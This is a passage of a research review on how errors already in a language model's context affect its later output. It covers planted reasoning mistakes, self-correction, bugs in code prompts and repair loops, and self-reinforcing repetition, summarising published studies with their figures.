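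Larger models did worse in one condition, when the researchers planted only the first 10 percent of an irrelevant thought. There, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant subject. In 29, it checked its reasoning at least once, but it checked only details and never whether it was solving the right problem.

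This result is consistent with larger models giving more weight to their context, but it does not show that they are more sensitive to their own errors, because an irrelevant thought contains no mistake about the question and works more like a change of subject. Full-length incorrect solutions often ended with a final answer, which gives a model a natural place to stop and may have added to the harm. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect and full misdirecting thoughts raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half of the original level at most. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

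*ARBOR* (2026) found a related pattern in unaltered reasoning. It classified failures in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Several kinds of single-step failure were rarer in the larger models, but failures in which a model commits to or misjudges a whole line of reasoning were not. The latter include the kinds associated with wrong answers.

### Why a single altered step does little harm

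Other experiments have found that reasoning models recover very well. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered one step in a model's own correct chain of thought, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there eight times. They did this at five points in each chain and tested nine open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and random characters. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Larger models did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

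The choice of problems explains much of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and everything before the altered step was correct. The bad-beginning experiments used problems on which models often fail and replaced the whole opening. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested the effect of difficulty by inserting distracting reasoning into models' chains of thought and sorting the questions by how often each model normally solved them. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 41 percent of the time on questions it solved in one of eight tries, and 91 percent of the time on those it always solved.

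Factors other than difficulty also affect recovery. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered only 53 percent of the time on questions it always solved, and LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, only 15 percent. Both are many times larger than Qwen3-1.7B, so training seems to matter more here than size.

Von Recum and colleagues found that recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning introduced no errors, but the models then wrote less, expressed less doubt and were less accurate. An experiment that plants errors in a different style from the model's own may therefore measure the effect of the style as well as the effect of the errors.

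### Correcting one's own error and a user's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models are worse at spotting errors in their own work than in someone else's. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the reply that the model was writing. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The other tests used school mathematics problems with planted errors and harder problems with errors that language models had actually made.

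Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 20 percent after its own, the blind spot is 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

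Some models can run with or without reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives average accuracy after an error in the model's own reply. The middle column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, plus "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
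| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

A single word nearly eliminated the gap, so the models could already correct most of these errors but failed to start. Tsui attributes this failure to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example contains 30 in one set of reasoning data and 170 in another.

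The blind spot may depend less on who wrote the error than its name suggests. The model starts a new reply after a user's error, but after its own error it is already partway through a reply and can end it there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears. When *Pigeonholing* placed both kinds of error in earlier turns, so that the model always began a new reply, the user's errors often did more harm than the model's own.

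*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers some evidence that the source a claim is attributed to affects whether a model corrects it. Models made more corrections when their own claim was presented as coming from an outside source than when they were told to distrust themselves. The gain was largest for ordinary instruction-tuned models, while models that already found most errors had little room to improve. Each condition had only 30 trials.

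Planted errors also make correction look easier than it is. Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case looking again would not help.

### What reasoning training improves

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which predates reasoning models, reported that models could rarely find a faulty step but could often repair it if someone told them where it was. Von Recum and colleagues repeated the test of finding the first wrong step on newer models, including two versions of the same Qwen3 model.

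| Task in which the error occurs | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Closing brackets | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |

The thinking version was much better on the three tasks where the instruct version was weakest and about equal on the other two. Reasoning training therefore helps models find errors, at least when they are prompted to look for them.

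The evidence on recovery is more mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking and instruct models on answers in which an evaluator had detected at least one failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as instruct models. On other tasks, such as the visual mathematics test MathVista, the rates were similar. The failures were the models' own, so they may have differed in severity between the two types.

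Reasoning models are less likely to correct a wrong answer that has persisted than one that keeps changing. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked two reasoning models for their current answer partway through a problem, then let them write up to 256 more tokens. When a wrong answer had stayed the same over recent checks, only 10 percent of the Qwen3 model's continuations and 5 percent of the DeepSeek model's reached the right one. When the answer had kept changing, 31 and 28 percent did. Harder problems may produce more persistent errors, so persistence itself may not be what lowers the correction rate. In agent tasks, *SecondChance* (2026) found that GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from only 16 percent of errors without help.

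Reasoning training thus helps models detect errors and recover from them when the error is local and the model can solve the problem. On the simplest planted errors, much of the benefit seems to come from making the model check its work at all. A model that has adopted a wrong approach may check many steps without questioning the approach, and neither reasoning training nor greater size reliably prevents this.

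## Code models that write more bugs when the prompt contains bugs

A model that writes programs often has to build on faulty code, written either by a user or by the model itself. Researchers can test whether the finished program works, but they can't tell from a failed test alone how the earlier bug affected the result. The bug may have caused the failure by itself even though every line the model added was correct, which is an inherited error, or it may have led the model to write more bugs.

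### The Codex experiment

The oldest of these experiments used Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests.

The researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 of the problems. One problem asks for the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The buggy solution assumes that the first planet is closer to the sun, so it works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus. Before each new task, the prompt contained three problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.

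Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

This design comes close to meeting the definition of self-conditioning. The correct and buggy examples came from the same problems and had similar lengths, so long-context degradation can't explain the gap. Each task also asked for a new function that did not depend on the examples, so Codex could not have copied a wrong value from them. However, the researchers, not Codex, had written the bugs. This may have mattered less than it would for a chat model, because the prompt was only a file of code that didn't show who had written each part.

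Chen and colleagues described the result as misalignment rather than inability. They call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and recognize when the user wants it. Codex could write better code, since it did so after correct examples. The researchers assumed that it could also learn to recognize the instruction to write correct code, but they did not test this.

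They also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that Codex could no longer write good code after them. They thought this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and the bugs were common kinds, such as counting one step too far. If they are right, unfamiliar text explains the result less well than the Bayesian account, in which a model infers how careful the writer is.

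*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses tasks that larger models do worse on, points out that larger Codex models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy examples. The gap between accuracy with and without buggy examples grew with model size, but this does not prove that larger models are more sensitive to bugs, because they again had more accuracy to lose.

Codex was trained only to predict the next token. Chen and colleagues suggested that removing buggy code from the training data or using reinforcement learning from human feedback might reduce the problem. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, so the strength of the effect in 2021 is a poor guide to its strength in current models.

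### One altered operator

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, placed the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. They built two sets of unfinished programs:

- **buggy-HumanEval:** They took correct HumanEval solutions and changed one operator to its opposite, such as a plus to a minus. They kept the changes that made a test fail and cut each program off at or after the changed line. This produced 1,896 unfinished programs from 107 problems.
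- **buggy-FixEval:** They paired rejected entries from programming contests with the same person's later accepted entries, and gave the model the first half of one or the other. After manual checks, 292 pairs remained.

Whether unfinished code works depends on how it is completed, so Dinh and colleagues define a potential bug as a small edit that makes a previously working completion fail.

In one example, a function receives a list of deposits and withdrawals and must report whether the account balance ever falls below zero. The original code adds each amount to a running balance, but the altered code subtracts it. With deposits of 1 and 2, the balance becomes −1 and then −3, so the usual next line reports an overdraft that never happened. The table shows some possible ways to finish the function.

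| Line in the prompt | The model's next line reports an overdraft if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the amount | the balance is below zero | Correct program |
| Subtract the amount | the balance is below zero | Inherited error: this ending was right for the original code |
| Subtract the amount | the balance is above zero | Correct program: the ending makes up for the altered line |
| Subtract the amount | the balance is zero or below | New error: this ending is wrong for both versions |

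The altered operator almost always led to a failed program. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests on buggy-HumanEval for four open code models.

| Model | Original beginning | Altered beginning | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M-mono | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

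All four models did better with only the problem description than with code that was correct except for one operator. Larger models did much better than smaller ones when given only the description, but only slightly better when given the altered code.

Dinh and colleagues attached the endings that models wrote for altered code to the original beginnings, which helps separate inherited errors from new ones. For CodeGen-2B-mono, 40.8 percent of the resulting programs passed. The model's pass rate had dropped by 52 points on the altered code, and about 38 of those points came from endings that were right for the original code. The other 14 came from changes in what the model wrote. Not all of these changes were new bugs, because an ending that compensates for the altered line fails when the line is correct.

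In 90 percent of the cases examined, the model's most common ending was the same with and without the altered operator. Most of the large drop in the pass rate therefore came from the model continuing the code as if the bug were not there, not from self-conditioning, so the drop is weak evidence that bugs cause further bugs.

A language model's token probabilities can reveal many of these bugs even when the model fails to account for them in its completion. Dinh and colleagues compared the probability of each token in the prompt with that of the model's most likely token at that position. The line with the largest difference was the altered one about 82 percent of the time. When another model rewrote the suspicious line before CodeGen-2B-mono completed the code, the pass rate rose from 3.1 to 24.9 percent. But this procedure sometimes damaged correct code, and lowered the pass rate on unaltered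 prompts from 54.9 to 49.6 percent.

Bugs in real submissions were harder to handle. On buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-2B-mono's pass rate fell from 37.8 to 4.3 percent, and rewriting suspicious lines raised it only to 7.2 percent. Attaching the model's endings to the beginnings of the accepted submissions gave a pass rate of 4.6 percent, so here most endings were wrong for the correct code too. The bugs may have led the model to write many new ones, but the two versions of a program can also differ in other ways, such as where the halfway point falls, and an ending that suits one may not fit the other.

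### Bugs that a model may have memorized

A model can also reproduce an old bug that is not in its context. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied 546 bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave seven models only the code above each faulty line and asked them to continue it. They then measured how similar the text of each model's first line was to the buggy line and to its later correction, but did not run the code.

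On average, 151 of a model's lines matched or resembled the correction, 149 matched or resembled the bug, and the rest resembled neither. The paper reports that 44.44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although pooling the counts in its results gives about 40 percent. The share ranged from 15 percent for the small open model Gemma-7B to 83 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately, had a share of 37 percent and also wrote correct and buggy lines about equally often.

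Because the prompt ended before the bug, these results do not show that bugs in the context lead to more bugs. One explanation is that the models had memorized the faulty code during training, since both the buggy and the corrected versions of these projects are public. Guo, Ye and colleagues also tested two of the models on newer bugs, which were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o's share of identical bugs fell from 83 to 21 percent, while Gemma-7B's rose slightly, from 15 to 19 percent. The fall for GPT-4o is what we would expect if it had memorized the older bugs, although the two collections also contain different kinds of programs.

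Some matches may also occur because the mistake is easy to make. In one historical bug, the code should have read from two objects in turn but read from the first one twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake, which a model could easily make without having seen the original bug.

When a model writes the same bug in two functions, the first copy may have caused the second, or the model may have memorized both from its training data. Removing the first copy and checking whether the model still writes the second would help distinguish these explanations.

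### Repairing the same program repeatedly

When a model's program fails its tests, a common procedure is to send back the error message and ask for a new version. The model then works with its own faulty code in the context. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, followed 18 models through a first draft and up to five repairs on HumanEval. They modeled the effectiveness of attempt *t* as

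*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × e^(−λ*t*)

where *E*₀ is the share of problems solved by the first draft and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, λ was 0.77, which gives a half-life of 0.9 attempts. Most models lost 60 to 80 percent of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

The rate can fall even if earlier bugs have no effect, because problems differ in difficulty and models solve the easy ones first. The success curves of agents can fall for the same reason.

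*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) suggests that such differences between problems are very large. In the study, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several first drafts for each problem and then revised the failed ones. A failed draft was 36 times as likely to be fixed in revision if another first draft for the same problem had passed as it was if all of them had failed. More than half of the total improvement came in the first round of revision.

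Improvement through repair is equally hard to interpret, because extra attempts cannot reduce the number of solved problems if programs are left unchanged once they pass their tests. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found that up to five attempts helped all seven models tested. According to *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while other models stopped improving early. Models usually fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but had more trouble with faulty logic. Neither result shows whether the models would have done better without their failed code in view.

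Reasoning models can appear better at repair because they have more failures to repair. In Adnan and Kuhn's tests, repair raised the score of Phi-4-reasoning from 59.1 to 81.1 percent and that of the ordinary Phi-4 from 83.5 to 93.3 percent. They emphasize that the reasoning version gained more than twice as many points, but it had also failed on many more first drafts, probably in part because its answers were harder for the testing software to process. The reasoning version repaired 54 percent of its failures, and the ordinary version repaired 59 percent.

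### Repairing compared with starting again

Comparing repair with a fresh start gives better evidence. Adnan and Kuhn gave each model six attempts in total but cleared the conversation partway through, so the model started again from the problem description. They used each model's fitted curve to choose an earlier and a later restart point.

| Model | No restart | Earlier restart | Later restart |
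|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so Llama's gain of 9.8 points is 16 problems, while a change of less than one point is a single problem. The larger gains suggest that a failed program can make further attempts less successful, as failed drafts did in the contextual-drag experiments. But the gains can't be attributed to removing the bugs alone, because a restart also removes the error messages and the rest of the conversation, and gives the model another chance to choose a different method.

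*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) also found that repairing programs can work less well than drawing the same number of independent ones. In one case with up to 22 samples, repair achieved 0.97 times the success rate of independent drafts. Much of the difficulty lay in diagnosing the bug. When a human programmer's explanations replaced GPT-4's own, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

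*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* makes a more direct comparison, on newer models. The model received either a critique of its program alone or the critique plus the full history of its revisions. The full history did not improve the overall recovery rate. On the harder of two sets of problems from the APPS benchmark, it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points, though either the old bugs or the longer context could be responsible. *Pigeonholing* found larger losses in coding after wrong replies, but it compared them with prompts that had no earlier reply.

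When the model saw only the critique, about 38 percent of the drafts that never recovered led to the same wrong program for ten attempts. When it saw the full history, about 49 percent did. The history may have increased repetition, but the two groups may not have contained the same drafts. The model often repeated itself even without the full history, which suggests it was very likely to write that program anyway.

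### Extending a program over many versions

A model may have to add to code it wrote in an earlier conversation, without any record of why it wrote the code that way. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, each running as a coding agent, on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At every stage, the agent received new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

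One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that writes rules specifically for Python at the first stage may have to rewrite much of the program later, even if its first version has no bugs.

Orlanski and colleagues scored each stage in several ways. The strict score requires the program to pass all tests, including those from earlier stages. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score counts only tests of the main functions in the new requirements.

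| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |

No agent completed every stage of any problem under the strict score. GPT 5.5 had the best strict and isolated scores of the 15 models. But in nearly half of the stages where its code met all the new requirements, the code failed at least one test from an earlier stage. Some of these failures came from old bugs the agent had carried forward, and others may have come from new code breaking something that used to work.

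The isolated score resembles turn accuracy, but it does not fully remove inherited problems, because a new feature may fail if it relies on an old function that contains a bug. Later stages may also be harder in themselves. Across all models, the core score fell from 64.6 percent at the first stage to 35.5 percent at the last, and any of these causes could have contributed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code separately from whether it worked. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. The other, structural erosion, is the extent to which complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

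mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 67 percent. If the agent then adds a feature to the large function, raising its complexity to 20 and its length to 121 lines, its mass rises to 220 and erosion rises to 220/300, or 73 percent.

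Erosion increased in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In 473 open-source Python projects used for comparison, the code deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. These measures do not count bugs, and verbose code can still work well.

Telling agents to write good code is a limited test of whether poor code leads to more poor code. The instructions lowered erosion and verbosity in the first version but did not slow the later deterioration. A cleaner start should have slowed it if the agents were imitating the quality of the existing code, so the result fits better with a steady habit of adding new features to existing functions. But the cleaner programs still had flaws, so the instructions may not have improved the code enough to reveal an effect.

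*SlopCodeBench* shows that capable models from 2026 have difficulty building on their own code, but it does not isolate the effect of earlier bugs. Of the studies on code, the Codex experiment isolates that effect most clearly, but it used much older models.

A stronger test would stop an agent before a new stage and have it continue from each of three versions of its program: its own, one with the bugs fixed but the same structure, and one with the bugs fixed and a better structure. Comparing the results on tests that do not depend on the old bugs would show how much of the later trouble comes from the bugs and how much from the design. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never replaced an agent's code, because they wanted each agent to build on its own decisions.

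## Measurements of self-reinforcing repetition

In the repair experiments, models often wrote the same wrong program many times in a row. One possible reason is self-reinforcement, in which each copy of a text in the context makes another copy more probable. Researchers can measure this from the probability of each token, without judging whether an answer is right.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, first described the effect as a feedback loop. They repeated a phrase in the input of GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and found that the phrase became more probable with each copy. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, whether short or long, and even with randomly generated ones.

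### The repeated-sentence test

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this observation systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, gave the text to a model, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token in each copy. If the sentence were "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after the first "I love" with its probability after the second. The model generates no text in this test, so random sampling doesn't affect the results.

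The study used three measures. The average token probability is the mean over all the tokens in one copy of the repeated text. The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable in that copy than in the first. The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice at that point. The table illustrates the measures with invented numbers.

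| Token | Probability in first copy | Probability in second copy | Top choice in second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 0.12 | No |
| love | 0.01 | 0.40 | Yes |
| oranges | 0.01 | 0.60 | Yes |
| . | 0.32 | 0.28 | Yes |

Here the average token probability rises from 0.09 to 0.35. Three of the four tokens became more probable, so the rate of increased probability is 75 percent. The winner rate is 50 percent because one of those three, "I", is not the top choice.

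Xu and colleagues tested a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of tokens were more probable than at their first appearance. With further copies, all three measures rose almost without interruption until they leveled off. They rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences that were probable to begin with.

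### How greedy decoding turns reinforcement into a loop

In one example, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated that sentence until the output ended. Greedy decoding had chosen the most probable token at every step, which produces the kind of sentence that reinforces itself most strongly. Once the next sentence began the same way, the first copy made the same continuation more probable, and greedy decoding selected it. The second copy then made a third more probable. Greedy decoding never picks a less probable token, so the repetition continued.

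A high average token probability does not guarantee a loop, because a single low-probability token can end it. Greedy decoding repeats the whole sentence only if each of its tokens is the most probable choice. With random sampling, the chance of another full copy is the product of the token probabilities, so small increases in high token probabilities can raise this chance a lot. For a sentence of 20 tokens, it is 12 percent if each token has a probability of 0.9, 82 percent at 0.99 and 98 percent at 0.999.

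Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for reinforcement in text that a model had written itself. They counted the four-token sequences that recurred with a higher average probability than before. In text from GPT2-XL, these made up 37.8 percent of all four-token sequences under greedy decoding, but only 4.8 percent under sampling from the five most probable tokens. But a sequence must recur to be counted, so sampling may have lowered the figure only by producing fewer repetitions, not by weakening the effect of each one.

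### From repeated sentences to copied answers

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in larger models. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also tested other sentences on OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model. Even random strings, which had shown a weaker effect in the 2022 experiments, approached a probability of 1.

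Repetition can reinforce itself even when the copies are not identical. Yan and colleagues kept some tokens of a random sentence and replaced the rest with new random tokens in each repetition, as in "Apple logo is red" followed by "Apple juice is red". A single shared token was enough to produce some reinforcement. When two shared tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, however far apart they were. The effect grew with model size, especially for separated tokens.

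A list of solved exercises has the same structure, since "Answer:" repeats and the answer after it may too. To test whether this biases a model, Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five solved multiple-choice questions and rearranged the options so that the right answer was always D.

| Five solved examples | Accuracy when the answer is D | Accuracy when the answer is A, B or C | Overall accuracy |
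|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| Always D | 77.2% | 58.1% | 62.8% |

The overall figures, calculated from the other two columns, barely changed. The model had shifted toward D, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. All the examples were correct, so the repetition caused the new mistakes.

If a model's earlier replies give the same wrong answer several times, self-reinforcement makes the model more likely to give that answer again, just as it would with a correct one. This would explain why the small models in *Pigeonholing* copied a planted option more often when it appeared more times. It is a poor explanation for errors in the running-sum task, because the right total changes from turn to turn.

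### Training data or decoding method

Holtzman and colleagues blamed loops on decoding methods that look for the most probable text. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods and counted those that ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.7 percent of passages, compared with 0.2 percent for random sampling, which is about the same as in human text. Both methods used the same model, so the difference must come from the decoding.

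"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" (Holtzman et al., 2020) argued that human writing is rarely the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. But pure random sampling often selected very unlikely tokens and produced incoherent passages. The paper therefore proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and draws from that group.

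Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attributed repetition to the training data instead. They sorted the text within each of five collections by how repetitive it was, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. They measured repetition as the share of word pairs that are duplicates, so a passage with 100 pairs, 60 of them distinct, scores 40 percent.

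This correlation could have other causes, because repetitive texts may differ from other texts in subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on a complete collection but prevented it from attending to many of the repeated phrases. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The results below are for Wikipedia text and greedy decoding. Lower perplexity means better prediction of human writing.

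| Training | Repeated word pairs in the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |

Human text scored 3.6 percent. Hiding repeated phrases removed most of the excess, which is strong evidence that models learn to repeat from ordinary text. Hiding them also made the model worse at predicting human writing. What it had learned was therefore useful, because names and topic words recur in real documents. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

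But human writers seldom repeat a whole sentence back to back. Xu and colleagues found such repetition in only 0.02 percent of the sentences in their Wikipedia collection. A model that loops is therefore treating whole sentences like names and topic words, which do tend to recur.

The two explanations are compatible. Holtzman and colleagues varied the decoding method with the same model, while Li and colleagues varied the training and always used greedy decoding. Training determines how probable a repetition is, and decoding determines whether it turns into a loop. Li and colleagues call the data the more fundamental factor, but experiments with a single decoding method cannot show which factor matters more.

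Their results for later training also suggest that repetitive data leads to repetitive output. In text from Llama 2 7B, 47.8 percent of word pairs were repeated before instruction tuning and 15.1 percent after tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. Tuning instead on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia raised the figure to 54.1 percent. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less conclusive than the one with hidden phrases.

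Among OPT models, repetition dropped sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then changed little, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Yan and colleagues found stronger reinforcement in larger models, but they supplied the repeated text, while Li and colleagues counted repetitions that the models produced themselves. Both results could hold if larger models start repeating themselves less often but respond more strongly once a repetition is in their context.

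### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements confirm the effect but show that loops can begin in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written texts, and 82 percent led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then gave the models each repeated passage twice, without the original opening, and the models produced the same loop. Although the text was identical, the probabilities started much lower and rose more steeply than with the original opening, so a loop does not require high confidence at the start.

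*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the repeated-sentence test to 200 copies and eleven instruction-tuned and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After one copy, a typical token of the sentence already had a probability above 90 percent in every model. After 200 copies, the chance of any other token was about one in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the effect was weakest, and about one in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B, where it was strongest.

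Nucleus sampling can make a loop inescapable once the loop's tokens are probable enough. If the threshold is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.92, that token reaches the threshold alone and the program discards all the others. Chen and Wang call this a lock. A whole sentence locks when every token in it does. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, and by the end of the test between 71 and 100 percent of the repeated texts were locked. The figure was 88 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning training did not remove the effect there.

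Sampling from all tokens never locks a model in a loop, but the chance of leaving can be very small. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy was about 10 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. A loop like Qwen3-8B's would usually outlast any practical length limit. Nucleus sampling thus helps prevent loops, as Holtzman and colleagues found, but can prolong those that do start.

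The test exaggerates how often this matters, since users rarely supply 200 copies of a sentence. Chen and Wang therefore also let models write freely, using the settings recommended by the models' developers. Qwen3-4B looped in 20.8 percent of structured outputs, such as tables, lists and JSON data, and in none of its prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16.1 percent of structured outputs and 7.2 percent of prose. On another set of prompts, which included reasoning tasks, Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6 percent of outputs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 4.5 percent. The larger model is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason for its lower rate.

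Similar effects occur in other kinds of model. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gives an example from a pruned model, which has had some parts removed to save computing power. In the example, the probabilities of a repeated sentence quickly approached their maximum. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models said it more often after more insertions.

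### When more copies help less

The text measurements above all took the probability at a point where the model could continue the repeated pattern. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability either directly after the copies or at the end of a new sentence that followed them. Directly after the copies, the probability rose as copies were added and then leveled off in the three models tested. At the end of the new sentence, the average probability rose at first and then fell in 12 of 13 open models. For Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.22 after three copies and was 0.07 after 30.

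Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, measured as the drop from each word's peak to its value at 30 copies. But the peak is the highest value on the curve, including the value at 30 copies, so the drop can never be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive. The downward turn in the average curves is better evidence of a decline. Even so, 30 copies still had a large effect. In four models examined more closely, the noun's probability after 30 copies was between 0.04 and 0.26, compared with less than 0.001 after 30 copies of an unrelated word.

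Self-reinforcement is therefore strongest where the model can continue the same text. In a conversation, a new question usually separates one answer from the next, so repeating an answer may not have the growing effect seen in the repeated-sentence test. But Wang used isolated nouns rather than answers, and the repeated "Answer:" before each reply may restore some of the pattern.

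## Why reasoning models fall into loops

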